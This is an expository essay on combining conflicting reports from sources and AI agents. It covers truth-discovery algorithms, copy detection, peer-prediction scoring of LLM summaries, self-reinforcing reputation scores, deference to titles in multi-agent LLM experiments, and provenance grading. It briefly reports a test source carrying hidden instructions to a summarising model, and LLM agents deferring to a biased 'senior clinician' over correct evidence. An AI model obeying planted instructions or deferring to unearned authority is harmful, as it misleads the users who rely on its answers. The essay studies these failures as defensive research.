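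*From Appearance to Essence* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) tested a less extreme case, with 20 possible answers per question. Four fifths of the sources were right 20% of the time and the rest were right 80% of the time. A majority vote got 58.7% of the answers right, Sums 63.9% and TruthFinder 66.2%. SimpleLCA, a relative of Dawid–Skene with one honesty rate per source, got 87.1%, while 3-Estimates, which did best on the books, got only 18.4%. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter a great deal when good sources are in the minority.

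A designer who wants to choose a method by testing needs an answer key that covers many of the questions. Fang and colleagues found that the ranking of the twelve methods in their study wasn't fully correct until the key covered 60% of the questions. In four of the five real collections above, the key covered less than 8%, so some of the narrow wins in the table may be due to which questions happened to have known answers.

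The answer keys also have errors. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, gathered share prices and other stock data from 55 websites and flight details from 38. Sources disagreed on 70% of the items, and only 70% of the correct values had majority support. The algorithms they tried found the correct value for 96% of items on average, though none was consistently best. But for the stock data, "correct" meant the winner of a vote among five popular financial sites, so a mistake that most of those sites shared would have counted as correct.

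### Detecting copies

Copy detection looks for agreement that independent sources would rarely produce. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), the key evidence is shared mistakes. A question has one right answer and several wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the right answer but should seldom make the same mistake.

To see how much more strongly a shared mistake suggests copying than a shared correct answer does, suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If one source copies, it takes 80% of its answers from the other and works out the rest itself.

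- A shared wrong answer is about 40 times as probable if one source copied.
- A shared right answer is only 1.2 times as probable.
- A disagreement is one fifth as probable.

On a yes-or-no question, a shared mistake is only about four times as probable under copying, so the receiver needs more of them.

The algorithm then reduces the votes of suspected copies. Depen, a 2009 system that Waguih and Berti-Équille describe, multiplies a source's vote by 1 − c × P(dependent) for each related source already counted, where c is the share of answers a copier copies.

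To use shared mistakes, though, the detector has to identify which answers are wrong. Depen starts with a majority vote, which selects the copies' answers in the three-copy example. The two correct sources then appear to share three mistakes. If the detector starts with a 20% probability that any two sources are dependent, it calculates odds of about 16,000 to 1 in favor of copying between the two correct sources. For any two of the actual copies, it calculates a probability of only about 30%.

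One outside check changes this. The copies share a known mistake on the checked question, so a detector that considers only that question rates each pair of copies about 91% likely to be dependent. Their three votes then count as about 1.35 in total. The right sources share a correct answer, which is weak evidence of copying, so their votes count as about 1.8 in total. The right answers now win on the unchecked questions too, where Sums with one check only tied.

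Looking for copying between sources improved results on one real dataset and worsened them on another. On the flight data, Accu reached 91.1%, while AccuNoDep, which doesn't look for copying, reached 79.2%. On the weather data, Accu reached 52.3% and AccuNoDep 64.4%. Waguih and Berti-Équille attribute Accu's poor result mainly to the natural similarity of weather data. The algorithms that look for copying also did very badly on artificial data where most sources were unreliable, because they treated chance resemblances as copying. Li, Dong and colleagues found that inaccurate information about copying can make results worse.

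Some of these false alarms come from assuming that all wrong answers are equally likely. Independent sources often make the same natural mistake, such as quoting last year's figure, and agents that run on the same model also tend to share errors. Flagging these agents as copiers is incorrect, but reducing their combined vote is still right.

Comparing every pair of sources is slow. In Waguih and Berti-Équille's tests, the algorithms with copy detection took more than 90 minutes on 10,000 sources, while the fastest ones took seconds. *Scaling up Copy Detection* reports methods that are 100 to 1,000 times faster and can handle thousands of sources in seconds on one server.

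### Rewarding informative agreement

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. It scores each source by how well its reports match those of others, after subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In September 2025, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, applied it to search tools that use a language model to summarise several web pages. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, has four steps:

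1. To judge a source, a model drafts a summary from all the other sources and splits it into separate claims. The source can't influence which claims it will be judged on.
2. The model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. The program scores the source against each of its peers and averages the results.
4. It drops sources that score below a threshold and has the model write the final summary from the rest.

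For source i, peer j and claim k, the score is

[i and j give the same verdict on claim k] − [i's verdict on a second claim matches j's verdict on a third]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it isn't. Two sources that support everything agree on every claim, but their verdicts on different claims match just as often, so they score zero. If π is the share of claims that are true, α is the share of claims a source addresses and η is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, the average score is

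2π(1 − π) × αᵢαⱼ × ηᵢηⱼ

Suppose half the claims are true and two sources each support 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If both address every claim, each scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32. A source that reverses some of its honest verdicts lowers its own η, which lowers its score if its peers are informative. Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough claims, honest reporting is at least as good as any other way of getting into the summary. It is strictly better than writing without looking into the facts.

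The method was tested on 300 questions from each of two collections. Every question came with four reliable documents, a fifth that argued plausibly for a wrong answer, and a sixth that contained hidden instructions to the summarising model. Another model judged whether the summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 22.7% | 3.3% |
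| Summary with an instruction to include only majority claims | 24.3% | 6.3% |
| Summary rewritten from claims that most sources support | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 70.7% | 74.3% |

These large gains probably come in part from removing the document with the hidden instructions before the model writes the final summary. In another test, Jiang and colleagues added four sources that contradicted every claim. A score based on majority agreement favored this bloc and ranked the document with hidden instructions above the truthful ones. Truthful Text Summarization gave the bloc scores near zero and kept the truthful sources on top.

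The proofs depend on three main assumptions. The claims must be independent of one another and equally likely to be true. The other sources must, on average, support true claims more often than false ones. Finally, the sources' verdicts on a claim must be independent of one another, given whether the claim is true.

Copying violates the last of these. Suppose three copies share one set of verdicts chosen by coin toss, and two honest sources have the error rates given above. Any two copies always agree on the same claim, but their verdicts on different claims match only half the time, so the pair scores 0.5, compared with 0.32 for the honest pair. Averaged over all its peers, each copy scores 0.25 and each honest source only 0.08, barely above the threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used. The bloc in their test was easier to detect because it gave the same verdict on every claim.

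Their main test also relied on copying, but there it helped the method. All four reliable documents were rewritings of one correct reference answer, so they agreed for the same reason that copies do. Nothing in the scoring rule would give four rewritings of a wrong answer a lower score.

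## How reputation weighting turns into deference to the established

Neither agreement among reports nor agreement between a receiver's verdicts and the reputations it used to reach them can replace an outside check. If a receiver settles a dispute in favour of the agent with the better record, then counts that decision as another success for the agent, the record grows without any new evidence that the agent is reliable. A receiving model may also give weight to a title, such as "senior clinician", that has no checked claims behind it. In both cases, the receiver ends up deferring to whoever is already established, even though each step looks like ordinary weighting.

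### When a score feeds on its own verdicts

Suppose A and B contradict each other on another 20 yes-or-no questions, and B is right every time. The receiver checks none of the answers. Its odds are 8:1 in A's favour, so it accepts A's first answer and records A as right and B as wrong. This increases A's lead in the next dispute.

After k such disputes, the beta formula gives A odds of (96 + k):6 of being right and B odds of 4:(2 + k). The odds favouring A in the next dispute are therefore

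(96 + k)(2 + k) / 24

| Disputes recorded | A's score | B's score | Odds favouring A in the next dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 67% | 8:1 |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 16:1 |
| 5 | 94% | 36% | 29:1 |
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 53:1 |
| 20 | 95% | 15% | 106:1 |

The receiver has been wrong 20 times in a row, yet its confidence in A has risen from 89% to 99%, or from odds of 8:1 to about 104:1. A's checked claims support only the original 8:1, so the remaining factor of 13 is deference.

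Recording degrees of belief instead of verdicts slows the process but doesn't stop it. After the first dispute, the receiver could credit A with 8/9 of a right claim and B with 1/9, then use the updated odds in the next dispute, and so on. The odds would reach 24:1 after five disputes instead of 29:1.

Suppose the receiver audits five of the 20 disputes and counts only those. A's record becomes 95 right and 10 wrong, and B's becomes 8 right and 1 wrong. The odds favouring A fall to about 1.9:1 (96:11 against 9:2). If the receiver audited all 20, the odds would be more than 3:1 in B's favour. But it has to leave its unaudited verdicts out of the record. If it audited five disputes and also recorded the other 15 as wins for A, the odds would be 19:1 in A's favour, higher than before the disputes began.

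The example is extreme, since B would rarely be right 20 times out of 20, and it is a calculation rather than a measurement of a working system. The mechanism requires only that a receiver add its own conclusions to the record it consults next time. An agent that keeps notes such as "A was right about the invoices" could do this even if nobody designed a reputation system.

### Why newcomers and rarely used agents lose most

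A's score hardly changes in the table, while B's falls sharply. A's 20 undeserved successes raise the odds by a factor of only 1.2, and B's 20 undeserved failures raise them by a factor of 11. False entries change a long record much less than a short one. If B had started with 75 right claims out of 100, the same 20 verdicts would have raised the odds from about 5.5:1 to 12:1.

After two recorded losses, B's score falls to 50% and its reports carry no weight. From the third loss on, the formula treats B's reports as evidence for the opposite. By the end, B's "no" multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 5.5, so the receiver would be more confident in A's "yes" than if B had said nothing. The formula starts treating an agent with no record this way after one loss, which lowers its score to 33%.

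An agent that the receiver seldom uses has the same short record and fewer chances to lengthen it. If the receiver also gives work to whichever agent has the highest score, the low-scoring agent gets no tasks and makes no claims to check, so its score could stay at 33% indefinitely even if it were the best agent available.

B can avoid being marked wrong by agreeing with A, because the receiver then records both as right. Agents whose owners tune them to keep good scores would probably drift towards A's answers. The receiver would then lose the disagreements that might have helped it notice A's mistakes.

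### Titles with no record behind them

In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. One agent was always called General Public. The other had one of nine authoritative roles, three based on formal position (judge, foreman, management), three on personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and three on expertise (specialist, expert, attorney). The agents alternated for 12 turns. The researchers asked General Public for its preference after turns 1, 4, 8 and 12, and compared each answer with the other agent's preference at turn 2.

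General Public usually moved towards the authority. With DeepSeek R1 on one set of writing samples, its agreement with "Expert" rose from 91.7% before Expert spoke to 100% by turn 4. With GPT-4o on the other set, agreement rose by an average of about 8 percentage points for roles based on respect or expertise, but by less than 2 for those based on formal position. General Public didn't follow GPT-4o's authorities when they rated the two pieces as equal, which they did in 12% to 45% of cases.

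Choi and colleagues chose a task with no correct answer, because two agents that both know the right answer will converge on it whatever their titles. The results therefore show influence but can't show whether it caused errors.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues isolated the effect of the title by taking conversations between two General Public agents and changing only the second speaker's name. They conclude that an agent with a title keeps its view, while the ordinary agent gives way. The GPT-4o figures support the claim about stubbornness better than the claim that the title attracts followers. On the samples that produced GPT-4o's 8-point rise, two General Public agents agreed 91.3% of the time at turn 1 and 97.5% at turn 12. With the second speaker renamed "Expert", the figures were 65% and 70%. Agreement rose slightly more without the title than with it, so some of the convergence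 comes simply from two agents talking.

If B adopts A's view because A refuses to change it, a receiver reading their conversation does not get a second opinion from B's final answer.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the effect of a senior title on a question that had a right answer. Five agents handled a clinical case in a fixed order. The first added risk scores, and the second applied the clinical guidelines and reached the correct treatment plan. The third, playing a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. An auditor then checked for allergies, unsafe treatments and dosing errors, and a summariser issued the final decision.

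When the auditor and summariser had no information about the clinician's standing, the team chose the correct plan in all ten runs. In another ten runs, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced but also noted that authorities may be wrong, and the team chose the wrong plan every time. The clinician's advice was equally flawed in both conditions, and the guideline agent had already supplied the right answer.

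Huang and colleagues call this failure deterministic, but ten runs can't establish that, because ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 69%. The auditor and summariser may also have taken the remark about experience as a hint from whoever ran the system, in which case they were partly following instructions. The result would still be just as relevant to designers, who often describe one agent to another in this way.

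They define excessive deference formally. If P(a | evidence) is the probability that action a is right given the evidence alone, and ω(a) is the extra weight that a gets from an authority's recommendation, deference is excessive when

arg max P(a | evidence) ≠ arg max ω(a) P(a | evidence)

and the system selects the authority's action when another action would in fact have been better. "Arg max" means the action with the highest value. This definition judges the weight by its result, so it would also condemn a weight that an authority's record fully justified, on an occasion when the authority happened to be wrong. Comparing ω with the authority's checked record would avoid that. The clinician had no such record, so any weight above 1 was unearned.

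The effect of status is usually much smaller than in the clinical test. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave models paired roles such as principal and teacher, or lead developer and junior developer. One agent tried to change the other's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's judgments about 80% of the time.

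| Model | Success when the junior agent persuades | Success when the senior agent persuades | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |

In each of three model families, the larger model had a smaller gap. The gap fell from 6.1 to 1.6 points in Llama and from 4.7 to 1.8 in Qwen (though the main results list 5.9 for the small Qwen model), but only from 4.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. It also tended to shrink as a conversation went on. Part of the gap may not reflect deference. Only the first two turns were scripted, and after that a model playing a principal may have argued more assertively than one playing a teacher.

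### The peer's answer, its reasoning and its record

A receiver that adopts a peer's answer might be following the peer or the peer's argument. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (*Who Convinced Whom?*, 2026) separated the two in small open-weight models. They reduced each message from a peer that disagreed with the receiver to either its final answer alone or its reasoning without the final-answer line.

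In Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only a peer's answer multiplied the odds of that answer, relative to the model's own, by about 1.8. Seeing only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, reasoning accounts for 69% of the two effects combined, and for 60% in Gemma-4-E4B. So these models respond more to arguments than to answers alone. The figures may overstate the difference, though, because the reasoning often makes the conclusion obvious even without its last line.

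The receiver's own explanation is much weaker evidence that it weighed the argument. Batra and colleagues studied agents that changed their answer after reading their peers' responses, and tested what they would answer before writing any reasoning. In Qwen, 65.4% of these agents already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of agents that changed their answer after reconsidering alone. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma showed the same pattern. Many of the explanations were therefore written after the model had already decided, so a receiver's explanation of why A is right doesn't show that it considered B.

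The researchers then described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table gives the factor, calculated from their results, by which each change raised the odds of the peer's answer.

| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | × 1.08 | × 1.8 |
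| Llama-3.1-8B | × 1.01 | × 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | × 2.2 | × 6.7 |

In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A title seems to do the most harm when the receiver has no record to weigh against it, as in the clinical test. Designers who have measured an agent's record should therefore show it, or leave the title out.

But the "record" in this experiment was only a phrase in the prompt, and the researchers attached it to both strong and weak arguments. A false claim to a strong record would presumably have the same effect. The models may also react too little when the claim is true. If "strong" meant a record like A's and "poor" meant no better than chance, the odds should change by a factor of 16.

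### How influence gets into the record

Titles and self-confirming scores can reinforce each other when a system uses a group's final answer to score its members. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate questions. When a group began split 2–1 and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. A system that scored agents against the final answer would usually record the original dissenter as wrong, whether or not it was.

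The agreement also contains less information than the number of agents suggests. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. After 12 rounds of debate on questions where the agents initially disagreed, this came to between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. In the main three-round runs, debate raised accuracy over a simple vote by about one percentage point at most. It also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than when the agents worked alone.

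People respond to names in a similar way. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Inoua, who was then little known. One version named only Smith, one named only Inoua, and one named no author. *Pandora's Box* reports that Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. It also reports that the researchers randomly assigned the three versions to reviewers whose invitations named no author, so a famous name couldn't affect who took part.

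Only 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's. The odds of rejection were about six times as high for the novice as for the laureate. The reviewers could read the whole paper, which should have removed most of the effect of its author's name. The experiment doesn't establish which recommendation the paper deserved, so it too measures only how much the name influenced reviewers, not whether they were wrong.

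A rejected paper adds nothing to its author's record, so the novice has less to show next time. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. According to *Pandora's Box*, Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman coined the term in 1968 to describe how high-status researchers tend to gain disproportionately more of what they already have.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it costs |
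|---|---|---|
| Score only independently checked claims | Verdicts that confirm themselves | Records grow slowly, and agents whose claims are mostly unverifiable never get one |
| Audit claims at random | Agents that never get a chance to prove themselves right | The price of the checks, and errors while the evidence accumulates |
| Hide the senders' identities | The influence of titles | The receiver loses sight of good records and shared sources |
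| Keep a separate score for each subject | Success in one field counting in another | Each record is shorter |
| Let old results expire | Reputations that outlast the performance behind them | The receiver throws away valid evidence |
| Cap each agent's weight | Dependence on one overrated agent | Several weak agents can outvote a strong one |

Scoring agents only on audited disputes stops the odds in A's favor from growing with each unaudited one, but B still needs nine audited wins to overtake A. If the receiver audits one dispute in four, that takes 36 disputes on average, and the receiver would accept A's wrong answer in the 27 it didn't audit. At $4 each, the nine audits would cost $36, so the wrong decisions may well cost more.

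The audits should also include claims on which the agents agree. Exactly one side is wrong in a yes-or-no dispute, so disputes alone misrepresent how accurate both agents are. If the records are accurate and A's and B's errors are independent, A wins eight of every nine disputes. A record made up only of disputes would therefore put A at 89% and B at 11%, although B is right about two thirds of the time overall. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for those two scores gives odds of 64:1 in A's favour, when the correct odds are 8:1, so the receiver would defer too much to A even though the checks themselves were sound.

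After their experiment with reviewers, Huber and colleagues concluded that unbiased review requires at least hiding authors' and reviewers' names from each other. Agents can keep more of the benefit of reputation than human reviewers can, because an ordinary program can hold the names and apply the scores while the language model receives only the reports. The model then can't respond to a title, but it also can't detect that two reports come from the same owner, or that a storage agent is making claims about customers, so the program has to check for these things.

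Hiding the other agents' names doesn't stop the receiver from favouring its own earlier answer. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the receiver's own previous answer, without changing a word of it, the odds that the receiver would adopt the message's conclusion rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. A sealed answer keeps another agent's title from shaping the receiver's first view, but it may make the receiver favour its own answer more.

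Scoring each subject separately would keep A's success with backups out of a dispute about consent, but it can leave much less evidence behind each score. An agent with 100 right claims and no mistakes has odds of 101:1 on a single overall score, but only 11:1 in each subject if those claims are split evenly across ten. A designer therefore needs subjects broad enough to collect a useful number of checks.

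Expiry helps only if the new entries are better than the old ones. If the receiver in the first example shrank both records by 5% with each new dispute and kept recording its own verdicts, the odds favouring A would reach 117:1 instead of 106:1, because unchecked verdicts would replace A's and B's checked claims as those faded. Expiry by date also hurts rarely used agents most. An agent that did well a year ago and has had no work since would return to the same 50% as a stranger.

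When the records are accurate, capping A's weight below 4:1 makes the group less accurate, because two agents with B's record can then outvote A. The group then decides by simple majority, which is right 86% of the time instead of 94%. The cap also needs a matching floor on low scores. With A capped at 4:1 and B's score at 15%, B's "no" would count as evidence for "yes" and raise the odds in A's favour to 22:1. The odds stay at 4:1 if the receiver refuses to count any agent's word as evidence for the opposite until independent checks support doing so.

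Huang and colleagues suggest capping the combined weight of each group of related sources, which would stop an owner from escaping the limit by running more agents. They also propose an automatic outside check whenever opinions are unusually uniform or one source has most of the weight, and a minority report that preserves evidence against the final decision. They didn't test any of these. The suggestions follow an experiment with a false news story, in which seven agents relied on well-known outlets and popular posts while three checked specialist sources. The summarising agent's final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. Since the badly informed agents were also the majority, a cap on prestige alone might not have helped.

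The easiest remedy is to tell a model to ignore status, but this can make it resist persuasion from anyone. When Vijjini and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to show no status effect, the gap between senior and junior persuaders fell from 2.5 points to 0.2, but persuasion also fell, from between 16% and 18% to under 2%. An agent that rarely changes its mind would ignore a junior agent's good argument along with a senior agent's bad one. The instruction had much less effect on smaller models, and in the clinical test a warning that authorities may be wrong didn't prevent any errors.

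### The cost of ignoring a good record

Any remedy that gives reputation less weight also gives accurate reputations less weight. If A's and B's records are accurate, A is right in 89 of every 100 disputes between them. A receiver that distrusts all reputations and treats the agents equally by picking at random will be right in about 50, so it will make about 39 more mistakes than one that always sides with A.

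Agents can give expertise too little weight even when no policy requires it. Batra and colleagues cite work by Pappu and colleagues (2026) suggesting that self-organising teams of agents may underweight known experts. A designer who removes names and scores to prevent deference also loses gains like those from Epistemic Context Learning, which matter most when one agent is much better than the others.

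The receiver can use audits to find out which danger it faces. Following A beats picking at random as long as A wins more than half of their disputes. If the 8:1 odds in A's favor were exactly right, B would win three or more of five randomly audited disputes only about 1% of the time, and all five about one time in 59,000.

In the example, B wins all five disputes, yet the score still favours A at 1.9:1. The score reacts slowly because the formula assumes that A's accuracy never changes, so 100 old claims outweigh five new ones. The receiver should look for an explanation instead of waiting for more results to shift the score. Someone may have replaced the model behind A, the questions may have moved outside A's subject, or B may always have been better than its four earlier claims suggested. Until the receiver knows the cause, it has good reason to check every dispute between A and B that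 it can.

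## Claims the receiver cannot check

Some disputes, like the one over the unrecorded phone call, will remain after the receiver has checked everything it can. Before falling back on the two agents' track records, the receiver should find out what is blocking the check, because some claims become checkable once the sender supplies the right material. Liu names two obstacles: facts that only the sender can see, and checks that take more resources than anyone will commit. Events that left no record and checks that finish too late are also obstacles, and they need different remedies.

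| Obstacle | Example | What could make the claim checkable | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is private to the sender's environment | "Our server runs version 4.2" | Logs, or a test that the receiver designs | Whether the sender left out other logs |
| The event left no record | "The customer consented by phone" | Usually nothing, unless the event left indirect traces | What the customer said |
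| The check costs too much | "All two million archived files open" | A test on a random sample | Rare faults |
| The check takes too long | "The archive will pass a three-day scan", when the deletion is due tonight | A reversible first step that buys time | Everything, until the scan ends |

### Logs, signed records and staged tests

Claims about the sender's own environment are often the easiest to make checkable, because the receiver can ask for the log and the command that produced it. The sender could forge both, so a test whose outcome depends on whether the claim is true is better where possible. For example, to test a claim that a server runs version 4.2 without inspecting the server, the receiver could send it a file that 99% of machines on that version accept but only 5% of older ones do. If the server accepts the file, the odds that it runs version 4.2 rise by a factor of about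 20.

Signed records help expose a sender that rewrites its history once a dispute begins. In Liu's design, each log entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the sequence. Whenever two sides synchronise their logs, each signs the other's latest fingerprint. A sender that later alters an earlier entry will contradict a fingerprint the other side already holds. A matching fingerprint shows only that the record hasn't changed since the exchange, so the entry may still have been false when the sender wrote it. Liu also concedes that a sender can withhold genuine records that don't favour it, because nothing proves that the set is complete.

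A signed credential is less useful for settling a disputed fact. It commits an owner to stand behind what its agent says within a stated scope, so the receiver knows who will answer for a false claim about consent but not what happened on the call.

Sampling reduces the work a check takes. If 5% of the archived files are corrupt, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the same sample will almost certainly miss corruption that affects only one file in 10,000. When there isn't time to finish a check before acting, the receiver can sometimes take a reversible action first, such as moving the records to locked storage tonight and deleting them after the scan.

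The phone call is the hardest case. A telephone bill might show that a 12-minute call took place, but a customer who refused could have talked for just as long, so the bill's likelihood ratio for consent is about 1. Peer prediction needs many overlapping reports and can't help with a single call. Liu's protocol requires both sides to sign any change to what one owes the other, so if the customer's agent had countersigned the consent, there would have been a record of it before the dispute.

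### Discounting a report

When the obstacle can't be removed, the receiver can discount the report. Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, a form of probability theory that keeps track of missing evidence, gives a formula for this. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A base rate a gives the claim's probability before any evidence, and the opinion converts to an ordinary probability by

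P = b + a × u

A sender's record converts into an opinion about the sender in the same way. For r right claims and s wrong ones, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Uncertainty is 2% for A and 33% for B, so the opinions still show that B's record is short. At a base rate of 50%, they give probabilities of 94% for A and 67% for B, the same as the beta scores.

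Let t be the receiver's trust in a sender, from 0 to 1, and let bₛ and dₛ be the sender's own belief and disbelief. The discounted opinion is

b = t × bₛ

d = t × dₛ

u = 1 − t × (bₛ + dₛ)

Suppose a sender reports a belief of 0.9 that the customer consented and a disbelief of 0.1, and the base rate is 50%.

| Trust in the sender | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
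| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 58% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

As trust in the source falls, discounting moves both belief and disbelief into uncertainty. The receiver knows less about the call but has no new reason to think the customer refused. Unlike a likelihood ratio, discounting never turns a poor source's yes into evidence for a no. This makes it safer when a low score may come from a short record or from unchecked verdicts.

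However, t should not be set to an agent's accuracy. If A reports consent with no doubt, setting t to A's score of 94% gives a probability of 97%, although A is right only 94% of the time. This happens because the formula treats the other 6% of A's reports as guesses, half of which will be right by luck. For yes-or-no claims at a base rate of 50%, t should be twice the accuracy minus 1, or 0.88 for A. That gives a belief of 0.88, an uncertainty of 0.12 and the correct probability of 94%. An agent that is right half the time gets a t of 0, so its reports change nothing.

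If the receiver replaces that opinion with a verdict and writes "the customer consented" in the file, the next agent to read it will take consent as a fact. If it records the belief of 0.88 and the uncertainty of 0.12, the next agent can see how uncertain the claim is and apply a rule such as deleting records only when uncertainty is below 1%. The three parts also distinguish situations that look the same as a single percentage. A probability of 50% can mean that nobody has any evidence, in which case one good check could settle the matter, or that plenty of evidence is evenly split, in which case one more report will hardly change it.

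Discounting applies again at every handoff. If a claim passes through three agents and each trusts the one before it at 0.9, a belief of 1 at the start becomes 0.73 at the end, and the remaining 0.27 is uncertainty.

### Grading the chain behind a claim

To discount a claim at every handoff, a system needs a record of which agents handled it. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a method from Islamic scholarship. After the Prophet Muhammad died in 632, sayings attributed to him were passed down through longer and longer chains of narrators. Scholars attached the full chain to each saying and kept biographical records that graded every narrator's integrity and precision. In Raja's version, a narrator is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a website, the program that extracts its text, one version of a model, or a person. Each narrator has a separate grade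 for each subject: reliable, acceptable, weak, rejected or not yet graded.

A chain takes the grade of its weakest narrator. A strong model at the end can't restore what a careless extraction step lost at the start. Raja makes an exception for steps where a model writes new text, since it may repair an earlier mistake. Such a step can raise a claim's grade only as far as the model's own, and only if other evidence supports the repair. If part of the chain is missing, the claim is graded weak at best, however good the known narrators are.

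The weakest-link rule is easy to explain, but it ignores the length of the chain. After eight handoffs at a trust of 0.9, discounting would leave a belief of 0.43, while the weakest-link grade would be the same as after one handoff. Raja acknowledges the problem when a claim passes through the same narrator twice, but it affects any long chain of imperfect steps.

A second chain can raise a claim's grade if it is independent of the first. At least one chain must meet a minimum grade, so weak chains alone can't make a claim look sound, however many there are. To test independence, Raja's software checks whether the chains share a narrator, a model family or an original source. Two sources that repeat the same popular mistake would still pass this test.

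Raja judges the content separately, by comparing the claim with what the system already holds. In a case study, a language model compared physics textbooks and reported 19 contradictions, and manual review confirmed them all. One was between p = mv, the classical formula for momentum, and p = h/λ, the formula for a photon. In all 19 cases, both sides were correct in their own domain, so the remedy was to add a qualification. The case study therefore shows that the check can find conflicts, but doesn't show whether it can find errors.

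The two judgments together decide what happens to the claim. "Serve" here means passing it on to users.

| Chain | Content fits | Content conflicts | Content check can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, all narrators reliable | Serve | Human review | Serve with a caveat |
| Good: complete, but some narrators are ungraded or middling | Serve with a caveat and seek corroboration | Hold for review | Hold for review |
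| Weak: a weak narrator or a gap | Hold and seek another chain | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Fabricated: a rejected narrator | Reject, and quarantine the narrator | Reject, and quarantine the narrator | Reject, and quarantine the narrator |

Raja considers a conflict in a sound chain the most informative case, because it means either the world has changed or the stored knowledge contains a hidden error.

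If A heard about the customer's consent from another agent and nobody logged that handoff, the chain has a gap, and A's claim waits for review. If the chain were complete and every narrator reliable, the system would serve the claim with a caveat. The matrix does not account for the stakes, so the caveat would be the same whether the claim was used for a minor choice or a deletion. Liu's arbitration rule does take the stakes into account.

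### The test on 20,000 textbook claims

Raja tested the framework on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks. Each passed through a simulated pipeline with one of two extraction programs and one of two model steps. Raja set fault rates of 1% and 18% for the programs and 2% and 15% for the model steps, then corrupted statements at those rates, for example by flipping a sign or dropping a "not". The system used 30% of the statements to grade the narrators and the other 14,001 to test the result.

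The audit loop, which adjusts grades as checks come in, recovered three of the four grades. It rated the 1% program reliable and the 2% step acceptable every time, and it rejected the 15% step in 49 of 50 combinations of subject and trial. It never graded the worst narrator, the program with the 18% fault rate. Raja says this is because that program appeared too rarely in the audited statements for any one subject. That is hard to reconcile with the described set-up, which assigned one of the two programs to each statement at random. The bad program should have handled about half of the roughly 6,000 statements set aside for grading, so the cause may be something else.

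Whatever happened here, a few audits can miss an unreliable source. Five audits of a source with an 18% fault rate will find no faults 37% of the time, and grading by subject can easily leave a source with fewer than five audits in each subject. Raja recommends tracking how much evidence supports each grade and treating a persistent shortage of evidence as a risk.

The framework also quarantined all 4,057 test statements that had passed through a rejected narrator, 29% of the total. Raja counts this as a success because the rule worked as specified. But the rejected step corrupted only 15% of what it handled, so most of the quarantined statements were probably correct. A source that is right 85% of the time provides evidence of almost 6:1, but under the rejected grade the system discards all of that evidence and judges each statement by its source alone.

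Raja had planned to compare the framework with a system that served the claims with the highest confidence scores, with both serving the same share of claims. The comparison was inconclusive because the framework never served more than 4.8% of claims, while the lowest target was 20%. None of the claims it served were corrupted, compared with 15% to 16% of those served by the other system. But a system that serves so few claims can easily avoid errors, and Raja also simulated a human reviewer who never made a mistake. The other system was also a weak comparison because its confidence scores came from surface features of the text before Raja added the faults, so they couldn't show which claims were corrupted.

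Raja blames the low coverage on the content check, which measured word overlap and couldn't determine whether most statements were right. Changing the grading policy helped only a little. In a separate series of runs, a more lenient threshold for downgrading narrators raised coverage from 7.1% to 10%, but grades recovered fell from two of four to none.

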